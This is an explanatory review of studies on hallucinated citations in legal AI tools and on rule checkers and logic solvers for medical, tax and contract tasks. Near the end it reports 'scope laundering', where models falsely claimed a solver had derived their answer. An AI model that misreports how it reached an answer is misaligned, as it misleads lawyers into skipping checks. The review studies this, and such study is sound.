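Legal research depends on details such as which court decided a case and whether a later decision changed the rule. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Legal publishers then began selling research tools that retrieve real cases and statutes before answering. A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval in one of the company's tools "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

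Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 concerned the law of a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts of cases, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded each answer by hand. On a sample of 48 answers, another grader agreed with the first 85% of the time.

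In the study, an answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no sources for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

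All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 21% were hallucinated for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include something false.

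These figures are out of date, because LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test and the models behind such products have improved greatly since 2024. The rates are much higher than the 4% in the oral-cancer benchmark, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the field of law. The legal tools used older models and had to search a vast body of cases and commentary instead of one document. Many of the questions also targeted known weaknesses, although the tools did badly on ordinary research questions too.

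The kinds of error are more likely to have lasted. An invented case is easy to catch because anyone can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. That check doesn't catch what Magesh and colleagues call a misgrounded citation, in which the case is real but doesn't support the claim. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real decision by another judge, with a working link. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and this one qualified only in the narrow sense that the linked case existed, which doesn't require the case to support the answer.

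Other citations led to decisions that contradicted the claims they were cited for. Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, which the Supreme Court rejected in that case. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as current law and cited the decision that struck it down. Both times, the search had found a relevant document and the model misread it. This kind of mistake is easy to make with court decisions because they describe the losing side's arguments and the rules under challenge before reaching a conclusion.

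Retrieval didn't eliminate fabrication either. Westlaw cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. It also generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a United States Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

A program can confirm in a fraction of a second that a case exists, but to find out whether it supports the claim, a lawyer has to read it, work out what the court decided and check that no later court has overruled it. Westlaw marks overruled decisions with a red flag. Magesh and colleagues never saw its AI tool cite one, but they did see it repeat statements from such decisions with no citation. They suspect that the tool wrote its answer first and added sources afterwards, leaving out any with a red flag. If so, a sensible rule against citing overruled cases left the false statement in place and removed the citation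 that would have helped a lawyer notice it.

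## Deterministic checks that reject or repair an output

Ordinary code can check some simple claims, such as whether a drug named in a translation also appears in the original. Developers can run these checks on each finished answer and reject those that fail, instead of relying on the model to follow its prompt. The same answer always gets the same result. The checks can also compare distant parts of an answer, and they work with commercial models that don't let developers block tokens.

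### From a draft to a verdict

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, describe a checker for medical advice that works in the usual loop:

1. The model drafts an answer and fills in a form about it, stating what kind of action it recommends, how confident it is and what information is missing.
2. Code reads the form and searches the answer for certain wording, such as drug doses.
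3. Fixed rules test the result. For example, one bars diagnoses and treatment recommendations in messages to patients.
4. If the answer breaks a rule, the software tells the model what to fix and asks for a new version, at most twice.
5. If the answer still fails, the software withholds it and refers the case to a clinician. It blocks an answer immediately, with no retry, if the model used another patient's identifier to look something up.

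The study tested five models on 200 invented scenarios. The last column of the table shows the results when no clinician was available and answers the model failed to repair went to the user.

| Model | Break a rule, no checker | Delivered to the user, with checker and referral | Rule-breaking answers reaching users, with referral | Same, without referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 79.5% |
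| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 65.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 88.5% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

With referral to clinicians, very few rule-breaking answers reached users, whichever model wrote them, but clinicians would have had to handle almost four in five of Qwen's cases.

Much of the difference came from repair. Qwen often returned a malformed form, and fewer than 10% of its repair attempts succeeded, because the software can't identify what to fix unless the form is readable. Sonnet and Gemma usually filled in the form correctly, and at least three quarters of their repair attempts succeeded. In Llama's remaining failures, it used the wrong patient's identifier, an error the software never sends back for repair. Qwen's 79.5% isn't directly comparable with its 65.0%, because its rate was 82% even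 when the checker blocked answers without requesting repairs. Something else, perhaps the prompt or the scoring, must also have differed.

The rates with referral are low partly because the checker enforces the same rules that define a violation. An emergency physician therefore reviewed 50 cases from a larger test. In that test, a 70-billion-parameter model answered questions based on real hospital visits, and no rule-breaking answer reached a user. Of the 30 answers the checker let through, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread lab result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, and no rule covered any of them. With one reviewer and so few cases, the true share of potentially harmful answers among those let through could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

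For the other 20 cases, the physician saw only the standard message telling the user to consult a healthcare provider. None of these messages was harmful, but all lacked critical information. Because the physician didn't see the answers the checker had withheld, the review can't show how many rejections were justified.

### Extraction errors and false alarms

A rule can test only what the code extracts. In Wu and colleagues' system, one rule requires a referral when the model reports low confidence, so it doesn't catch wrong answers reported with high confidence.

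In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) used software to check reports of suspected side effects that a small model had translated from Japanese into English for the drug company GSK. Reviewers found drug-name errors in 59% of the translations. The software looks up drug names in a dictionary and stops a translation if a drug appears in only one of the two texts. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug that the model had invented outright.

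The check could still miss a misspelled drug name. If the translation spells the name correctly once and misspells it later, the dictionary recognizes only the correct mention, and the two texts appear to match.

The method also raised many false alarms when applied to side effects. Many terms had no match even in the human translations used to train the model, perhaps because reports often describe side effects in ordinary words. A hard check on side effects would therefore have stopped many acceptable translations.

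The researchers also tried a soft check that highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high. Accurate translations tended to have higher uncertainty scores than inaccurate ones, so the highlighting could have drawn reviewers away from the errors.

Hakim and colleagues published a journal version in July 2025. An August 2026 review, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, lists their work among six studies of guardrails and other support for drug-safety staff. The review describes narrow tasks with a clear reference standard, such as screening prescription directions, as more practical in the near term than fully automated reasoning about drug safety.

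Errors are harder to detect in less structured claims. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that helps a German expert write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. Code extracts dates, serial numbers, phrases and whole statements from the expert's material and from the model's draft, then compares them. It matches dates and numbers exactly but ignores differences in format, so 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 count as the same. It compares free text using similarity scores and a threshold, so that check is not a strict rule.

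They tested it by inserting false content into reports and removing true content.

| Type of content | False content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Free-text statements | 72% | 65% |

The code could easily compare two serial numbers, so it probably never extracted most of the false values it missed. One error the paper describes is a slightly altered identifier in the middle of a sentence. The inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than those a model makes on its own.

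A high detection rate can come with many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are false, and a check catches 83% of the false ones but also flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 17 false statements and 49 true ones, so about three quarters of its warnings are false alarms.

The expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it, and needed 30% less time with it. Writing took half as long, but the final review took twice as long. The trial was very small. The researchers also didn't test the model without its checks, so the time saved may have come entirely from the drafting.

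Vague language makes extraction harder still. In Galitsky (2026), *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, a language model translates a question and background knowledge into a logic program, which checks whether the answer's main claim holds. The full method scored 0.69 to 0.85 on three sets of questions with inserted contradictions. On 1,200 invented patient complaints, written in everyday language that often only implied the symptoms, it scored 0.33, while a plain logic program scored 0.39.

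### Checking a report against its own findings

A radiology report has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnosis. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use clinical rules to check whether the impression of a model's chest X-ray report follows from its findings. For example, under these rules, a finding of a blunted angle between the ribs and the diaphragm implies fluid around the lung.

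A language model first turns the findings into a list of yes/no facts, treating anything the report doesn't mention as absent. For each diagnosis, a solver then looks for a situation in which those facts and the clinical rules all hold but the diagnosis is false. If no such situation exists, the diagnosis follows from the findings. Otherwise, the system labels the diagnosis a hallucination and removes it.

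This definition of hallucination concerns only the report, because the solver has no access to the image. If the model invents a blunted angle and concludes that there is fluid, the diagnosis passes. The system also deletes a correct diagnosis of fluid if the model leaves the angle out of its findings.

The test covered seven models and two collections of X-rays with known diagnoses. In all 14 comparisons, the filter raised precision (the share of stated diagnoses that were right) and lowered recall (the share of actual diagnoses that the report stated). Precision rose by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points, and recall fell by 1.0 to 9.2. For MedGemma-27B on one collection, precision rose by 17.8 points and recall fell by 3.3. For Lingshu-7B on the other collection, precision rose by 0.3 points and recall fell by 9.2, which in practice would mean more missed disease for almost no gain in precision.

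Singh and colleagues also report that "soundness", which they define as the share of diagnoses that the findings support, rose by 0.6 to 4.4 points, to 93–98%. A filter that removes every unsupported diagnosis should raise it to 100%, so these figures must measure something slightly different. Precision and recall are easier to interpret.

The guarantee holds only if both the clinical rules and the translation into logic are correct. GPT-5.2 drafted the rules and clinicians revised them. Experts found no errors in a sample of 100 translations, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

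*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) compares the report with the image instead. A second neural network looks for visual evidence of each finding, code tests the report's claims against that evidence, and the system rewrites the report without the unsupported claims. The code is deterministic, but the network that supplies the evidence can also make mistakes, which could remove a true finding.

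### Declining to answer at Amazon Pharmacy

At Amazon Pharmacy, a technician rewrites the doctor's prescription directions in standard language and a pharmacist checks them. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that suggests the wording to the technician. Stanford (2025) reports that standard language models initially made more errors on this task than the rule-based methods pharmacies were already using.

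MEDIC's language model doesn't write the directions. It labels the parts of the doctor's text, such as the dose and frequency, and ordinary code assembles them into a sentence. MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of five rules is broken:

- A labeled part conflicts with the drug database, as when the model finds "apply" for a tablet.
- The model finds more than one value for the same part.
- There is a dose but no verb, such as "take".
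- There is no frequency.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

On 1,200 prescriptions, a model trained on 1.5 million past directions made 1.51 times as many potential near-miss errors as MEDIC. The best of several setups using an early version of Claude made 4.38 times as many as MEDIC.

MEDIC made fewer errors than the model trained on 1.5 million directions because it declined to answer about a fifth of the prescriptions. For every 100 errors by MEDIC, the other model made about 151, 58 on prescriptions that MEDIC answered and 93 on those it declined. The other model, which had no rules, was therefore more accurate on the prescriptions that both answered. The best system might have used MEDIC's rules to decide when to answer and the other model to write the directions. The comparison also counts no errors for the prescriptions that MEDIC declined, although a technician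 who writes those directions by hand can make mistakes too.

When Amazon put MEDIC into use, near-misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the previous system, which already combined rules with machine learning. MEDIC also offered suggestions for 18.3% more prescriptions than the old system, so declining more often can't explain the drop. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed.

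Amazon says a pharmacist still reviews every prescription. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, but *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (September 2026) still rates them as less expert than pharmacists. It cites a trial in which a language model and a human reviewer together caught more medication errors than either did alone.

### A review of 21 clinical systems

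The 2026 systematic review *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* covers 21 peer-reviewed studies that combine language models with explicit rules or medical knowledge bases. It ranks four designs by "symbolic authority", or how much control the rules have over the output.

| Design, from least to most authority | Median gain in performance |
|---|---|
| Structured output | 9% |
| Rule-guided generation | 16% |
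| Knowledge retrieval | 26% |
| Repeated checking, with a veto or a new attempt | 40% |

The review's comparison can't establish its conclusion that the strongest results come from systems in which the rules can reject an answer, though the conclusion may be true. Only 14 of the studies reported a numerical comparison, an average of three or four per design, and their gains ranged from 3.1% to 125.6%. The ranking is also debatable, because it puts retrieval above rule-guided generation even though a model can ignore the retrieved text.

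A relative gain in accuracy depends heavily on the starting point. Improving from 40% to 56% is a 40% gain and removes about a quarter of the errors, while improving from 90% to 98% is only a 9% gain but removes four fifths of them. If the studies of vetoes started with weaker models or harder tasks, their gains would look larger for that reason alone.

Developers are also more likely to add a veto where the rules are clear and code can check the facts, and these may be the tasks on which any added structure helps most. A system that repeatedly checks its output also calls the model more often, and extra attempts can improve results even without a formal rule. The review reports delays of 2 to 88 seconds for such systems and costs up to 100 times higher. Some studies may also leave withheld answers out of the score, which would make a veto look better than it is.

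The review rated all 21 studies at high risk of bias, mostly because of weaknesses in their analysis, and only nine tested their system on outside data. To isolate the effect of a veto, researchers would have to run the same model on the same cases, with the same prompt and number of attempts, and change only what happens to an answer that fails the check.

### Which checks do the work

Challa and colleagues came closer to such a test by switching parts of one system on and off. They had three models write artificial lung-cancer records, which they used to train another model. They could apply three checks to each record. The format check required every mandatory field, and the vocabulary check required at least one recognized SNOMED CT term. The staging check required Stage IV for every M1 record and some stage whenever the T, N and M codes were present.

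In a batch of 512 records with no checks enforced, 29.9% had format errors and 20.1% had invalid staging. All the staging failures came from ClinicalCamel-70B, a model with additional training on medical text. Some of these records may have had no stage, since the check counts an empty field as a failure. A second batch of 512 records went through all three checks in order.

| Check | Records rejected | Model that wrote them |
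|---|---|---|
| Format | 148 | ClinicalCamel-70B |
| Vocabulary | 24 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Staging | 0 | – |

The staging check ran last and rejected nothing in this batch, because the format check had already removed all 117 records that the staging check would have rejected on its own. Without the format check, 31 incomplete records would have passed.

GPT-4o and Llama produced no staging contradictions, even when the researchers tested their records against a fuller set of staging rules. This fits the idea that large models learn widely published rules and make most of their mistakes on the facts of a case. The prompt supplied the T, N and M codes, so the models had no patient notes to misread. GPT-4o passed every check, but a third of its calls returned nothing, and the results exclude those calls.

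The researchers also tried adding two retrieved research abstracts to the prompt. GPT-4o's pass rate stayed at 100%, Llama's rose from 87.5% to 100%, and ClinicalCamel's fell from 22.9% to 13.8%. ClinicalCamel's output broke down partway through, and 75 of its 160 attempts contained no recognized medical terms. Llama's improvement may not be real, because all its records also passed the vocabulary check in three other batches written without retrieval. The researchers attribute those passes to how they set up the batches.

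They then trained a small model on each batch and tested it on real notes. On 737 lung-cancer notes, no version was more accurate than always guessing the most common code for T, N or M. A measure that weights rare and common codes equally was slightly higher with all three checks than with none (0.42 against 0.41 for T, 0.39 against 0.33 for N, and 0.58 against 0.53 for M), but they trained each version only once, so these differences could be due to chance. On 3,161 notes that also covered other cancers, every version got the T code right 59–62% of the time, compared with 35% for guessing the most common code, so the artificial records were useful there with or without the checks.

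This test could hardly have detected harm from invalid staging, because the model had to extract the T, N and M codes but not the stage, the field the staging check was meant to protect. A record that wrongly pairs M1 with Stage II can still help a model learn to recognize M1 in a note.

The records also had a mandatory field for health-equity factors, which the models filled in with no check on the content. A record could pass all three checks even if bias in the training data had led the model to link a patient's background to a later stage or a different treatment. Challa and colleagues didn't test for such links, and they advise against using the records to study health disparities until someone does.

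## Statutes and contracts run by a logic solver

Developers can have a logic solver do the reasoning, rather than leaving it to the model and checking the finished output for violations. They write the statute as a logic program, the model translates the facts of a case into the same notation, and the solver works out the result. Researchers call this translation from ordinary language into logic or code formalization.

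Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trace the idea of running legal rules as logic programs to 1986, when Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Language models can now do much of the translation into code that people used to do by hand.

### A dependent child in Prolog

Without the other conditions, such as where the child lived, the US tax code's age limits for a dependent child (under 19, or under 24 for a student) take two clauses in Prolog:

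```
can_qualify(Child, Year) :- age_at_year_end(Child, Year, Age), Age < 19.
can_qualify(Child, Year) :- age_at_year_end(Child, Year, Age), Age < 24,
                            student(Child, Year).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and a word with a capital letter stands for anything that fits. Suppose Alice writes that her son Bob turned 21 in March 2017 and was at university all year. The model turns this into two facts:

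```
age_at_year_end(bob, 2017, 21).
student(bob, 2017).
```

The solver then receives the question `can_qualify(bob, 2017)`. It tries the first clause, which fails because 21 is not less than 19. It then tries the second, which succeeds because 21 is less than 24 and Bob was a student, and returns yes. Anyone can follow these steps, and the same facts and clauses always give the same answer.

The solver can't hallucinate a step, but the model can still supply false facts or leave out true ones. If it omits the second fact, the solver returns no, because Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false. If a model also writes the clauses, it may put 25 where the statute has 24, and the solver will apply the wrong limit just as strictly. *Reasoners or Translators* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation in which the child in a "son" fact is the "agent" and the parent is the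 "patient". A model that swaps them makes Alice the son of Bob, and this mistake is easy to overlook because the program still runs.

### One hundred tax bills

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) tested the method on 100 invented cases from SARA, a dataset built on nine sections of the US tax code. SARA's creators edited the sections to remove ambiguity, then translated them and every case into Prolog by hand. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar. If the model's program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

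The table gives the number of right, wrong and unanswered cases.

| Method | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the tax itself | 76 / 24 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 48 / 52 / 0 |
| Model calculates twice, and the answers must agree | 73 / 9 / 18 | 41 / 17 / 42 | 42 / 13 / 45 |
| Model writes the whole program | 53 / 13 / 34 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 39 / 31 / 30 |
| Experts' statutes and five worked cases | 86 / 9 / 5 | 81 / 13 / 6 | 87 / 8 / 5 |

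Having GPT-5 write its own logic program nearly halved its wrong answers but also eliminated 23 right ones. With a program, it was right in 80% of the cases it answered, hardly better than the 76% it got right without one, so its programs failed almost as often on cases it could solve alone as on those it couldn't. Asking GPT-5 twice without a program and accepting only matching answers worked much better. o3, however, clearly improved when it wrote a program.

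With the experts' Prolog translation of the statutes, all three models did about equally well, although GPT-4.1 had answered fewer than half the cases correctly on its own. Each model had to translate only the facts, and the worked cases showed it how. This is good evidence that a solver can help, but the test is lenient because SARA's answer key comes from the same Prolog statutes that the system received. A mistake in the experts' translation therefore could not lower the system's score.

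### What a refusal is worth

Jurayj and colleagues also assign a dollar cost to each outcome. Overstating the tax costs the full excess. Understating it by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true amount incurs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing. A refusal costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing, according to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The average cost over all 100 cases is what a company would have to charge per customer to break even if it covered its customers' losses.

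GPT-5 on its own had a break-even price of $299, which is worse than refusing every case. When it wrote its own program, the price fell to $123. With the experts' statutes and worked cases, it fell to $15.78.

GPT-5's 24 errors cost an average of about $1,250 each, so a $270 refusal saves money if the chance of such an error is above roughly 22%. The nine errors that remained with the experts' statutes cost only about $25 each, so refusing those cases would cost more than it saved. A stricter version, which required two such programs to agree, reduced errors from nine to six but raised refusals from five to ten and the price to $29.28. The extra refusals account for the whole increase in price, so the avoided errors had apparently cost nothing.

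A few large mistakes dominate some of these averages. GPT-5's $299, for example, has a 90% interval of plus or minus $288. The price also excludes the experts' work on the statutes, and a $4,000 understatement adds nothing to it, though the taxpayer could still face a bill with interest.

### Changed numbers and contradictory stories

SARA has been public since 2020, so models may have learned some of its cases in training. In May 2026, Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed numbers in the statutes, changed amounts in the cases by up to 30%, and recalculated the answers. The table gives the percentage of tax bills that models got right before and after both changes. For the last column, the model translated the facts and a solver applied statutes coded by experts.

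| Model | Alone | With solver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 → 74 | 83 → 89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 → 66 | 83 → 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 → 62 | 88 → 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 → 73 | 88 → 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 → 54 | 83 → 84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 → 32 | 81 → 81 |

Across the 12 models in the study, average accuracy fell from 58% to 50% when the models worked alone and from 83% to 80% when they worked with the solver.

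Memorization probably explains only part of the drop. The researchers also tested whether the models could pick out the exact wording of a SARA case from close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 78% and GPT-4.1 at least 31%. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only two points when the numbers changed, while GPT-4.1 lost ten. The new amounts may be harder to calculate with, which would lower a model's accuracy but not a solver's.

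The solver lowered accuracy on yes/no questions that need no arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. All 12 models were more accurate without it on the original questions of this kind. GPT-5, for example, got 90% right alone and 81% with the solver. When the reasoning is that short, translating the facts seems to introduce more errors than the solver removes.

The paper's summary of earlier work understates the solver's benefit. It lists GPT-5 with expert-coded statutes at 50 right and 2 wrong, and concludes that Prolog did not increase the number of right answers. Those figures come from a stricter setting used by Jurayj and colleagues, in which a second program, written without the experts' statutes, had to give the same answer, which left 48 cases unanswered. In the simpler setting, 86 answers were right and 9 were wrong, compared with 76 and 24 for GPT-5 alone.

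Real taxpayers also contradict themselves. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) added conflicting statements to SARA cases, such as "Alice and Bob file jointly" in a story that also has them filing separately. They told the models to decline if the facts didn't determine an answer. The four most accurate models ignored the conflict and gave the original answer in 63–76% of cases. When asked in a separate prompt whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. A solver doesn't fix this by itself, because Prolog will accept both facts and may use whichever it reaches first unless a programmer has added a rule that they exclude each other. Running the separate check first would catch most such cases, and it lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five points.

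### When the model also writes the rules

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave models the harder task of writing both the clauses and the facts from scratch for each case. Its 6,232 tasks cover federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. The table shows GPT-5.1's results on subsets that the researchers picked for their difficulty. The first two rows give the percentage of right answers, and the others give F1 averaged over the two possible answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

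| Task | Answers directly | Writes a program | Writes a program after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Tax, yes/no | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Housing law, yes/no | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Each subset has only 28 to 80 cases, so the scores are uncertain by roughly 10 to 20 points either way. Programs helped GPT-5.1 calculate amounts but did not reliably help with yes/no questions, much as in the SARA results. The biggest gain was on baggage fees, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 6.2% to 85.8% after it saw examples. Models failed to answer more often when they wrote programs than when they answered directly, but many of the programs ran normally and gave a wrong result.

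GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got some cases wrong on every attempt. In housing law, over 90% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common problem was a wrong fact, such as the filing status. In baggage fees, every failure was numerical when the models had seen examples. Since a solver's arithmetic is reliable, these must be mistakes in the formulas or thresholds that the models wrote.

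Newer models are much better at writing such programs, at least from clear instructions. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) uses IRS forms instead of statutes, because the forms already break the law down into steps. A model writes one small function for each line of a form. Software runs the program on example returns prepared by people, compares every line with the example, and has the model rewrite any function that gives a different result. The researchers then test the finished program on separate returns written by accountants. The taxpayers' details are supplied as structured data, so the model doesn't have to extract them from a written account.

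For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38% of returns completely right on its own and 66% with web search. Its program got 95% right at the first attempt and 100% after repair. Judging by the percentages, the tests without a program covered about 50 returns and the tests with one about 40, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% right with web search and 53% with its first program, then 85% or 95% after repair, depending on the method. On the 2024 forms, however, a repair method that revised the program as a whole lowered GPT-6's score from 100% to 86%.

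A perfect score on test returns doesn't prove that the program matches the law. The 51 test returns exercised only about 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths for different kinds of taxpayer. Han and colleagues therefore sampled 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove each one equivalent to a reference version. They succeeded for 43. Six of the other seven contained a mistake by Opus. In the seventh, the reference version was wrong because it used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

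Solvers make such a difference here and so little elsewhere partly because these calculations are long. Some lines on these tax forms depend on chains of up to 30 steps. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that a solver added less than one percentage point on three standard logic benchmarks for strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The benchmark problems are fairly short, and the models already solved nearly all of them. On artificial problems that needed 14 to 17 steps, systems with a solver kept 76.7% of their accuracy, while models without one kept 62.2%. Models have improved since, so a solver is probably now worthwhile only on longer problems than before.

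### Contracts that leave things unsaid

The IRS writes its forms so that ordinary people can follow them line by line, but contracts rely much more on what both parties take for granted. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether five models could tell if a statement followed from a clause in a real non-disclosure agreement, contradicted it, or did neither. A solver checks whether the clause can be true while the statement is false. If it can't, the statement follows from the clause.

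The researchers relabelled 400 examples from an existing dataset by this strict standard. In 71 of them, a statement that earlier annotators had marked as following from the clause no longer counted as following from it. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. To conclude that the recipient can't use it for purposes not stated in the agreement, one must also assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

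The table compares the models' direct answers with those of a solver that worked from the same models' translations. An unsupported inference is a statement marked as following from the clause when the clause doesn't settle it. A missed inference is a statement marked as unsettled when it does follow from the clause. All figures are percentages of the examples.

| Model | Accuracy | Unsupported inferences | Missed valid inferences |
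|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 → 45.3 | 12.1 → 1.1 | 9.8 → 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 → 60.3 | 17.4 → 8.2 | 6.5 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 → 48.3 | 25.9 → 12.6 | 1.3 → 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 → 74.5 | 20.3 → 3.9 | 2.5 → 5.4 |

With DeepSeek, the solver almost eliminated unsupported inferences but more than doubled the missed inferences. If a translation leaves out an assumption that every lawyer would make, the solver can't use it. Failed programs also made things worse, and 23.6% of DeepSeek's gave no valid result after up to three rounds of repair. All of Claude's programs eventually ran, which may be why it was the only model whose accuracy rose. Claude's figures need some caution because the error types the paper lists for it add up to about 12% of examples, less than half the error rate its accuracy implies.

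The strict labels also favour the solver, because they define the right answer as what a solver would derive from a perfect translation. A lawyer might regard some of the solver's cautious answers as mistakes. Under the strict standard, DeepSeek's missed inferences are translation errors, but they still give wrong answers to someone who needs to know what a contract requires.

The researchers also showed each model its own formulas and asked it to classify the statement by running the solver. The models often reported that the statement followed or was contradicted, when actually running the solver on the same formulas showed neither. They had reasoned informally and presented the result as formal, which Wang and colleagues call "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% if invalid programs are excluded.

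Such an answer can still be right, and Claude was more accurate this way (83.0%) than with the real solver. But the claim that a solver derived the answer is a hallucination, and it could persuade a lawyer to skip a check. Developers can prevent this false claim by having ordinary code run the solver and display the result.

That wouldn't remove invented content from the formulas. One clause in the study required each party to return materials on request. The model's translation added rules that weren't in the clause, about what the recipient was allowed to do and which duties continued after the agreement ended. A solver would treat these rules as part of the contract.

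### Exceptions to exceptions

Legal rules often have the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". A logic program can represent this directly, with each "unless" as a condition for the solver to test. Simpson and colleagues tested models on an invented law for certifying spacecraft, with exceptions nested three deep. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 questions correctly. It was given ten more attempts at each of the other seven and got them wrong every time. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

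By April, most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed. Simpson and colleagues treat this as a problem for regulated decisions, because accuracy could also fall without notice. A fixed program avoids this problem because it changes only when somebody edits it.

The authors work for Aethis, which is deploying such a program. The program's perfect score on their own 225 questions means little, since it measures agreement with the formal rules behind the test. A better test used 949 questions from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal tasks. The program was more accurate than each of three leading models, by up to 41 points on some tasks. However, the company chose the nine tasks, and part of the largest gaps came from how one model handled the prompt's format.

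### Words the statute leaves open

*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) turns Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act into a program in Catala, a language designed for legislation. The article lets a bankruptcy trustee undo a sale if it was voluntary, it harmed creditors, and both sides knew or should have known that it would. It could apply, for example, if a director buys the company car a few months before the company goes bankrupt and, instead of paying, sets the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company.

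The logic is short, but the meaning of "voluntary", "harm" and "should have known" depends on earlier court decisions. Each of these terms is therefore a yes/no input to the program. A language model reads the case and similar judgments retrieved from a database, then fills in the answers. The program combines these answers with facts such as dates.

The system reached the court's verdict in six or seven of ten cases from outside the database, whichever of three models filled in the answers. The models' F1 scores were 0.82 to 0.89 on whether a transaction was voluntary, but only 0.10 to 0.25 on the questions about knowledge. Supplying earlier judgments made no clear difference. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same precedent for opposite conclusions about harm to creditors.

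The program did correct one error. A related article presumes knowledge for certain transactions in the year before a bankruptcy. Mistral's model applied this presumption to a transaction from 2005, although the bankruptcy was in 2009. The program compared the dates and rejected the presumption. The model's written explanation still relied on it, so the user would have read reasons that the program hadn't used.

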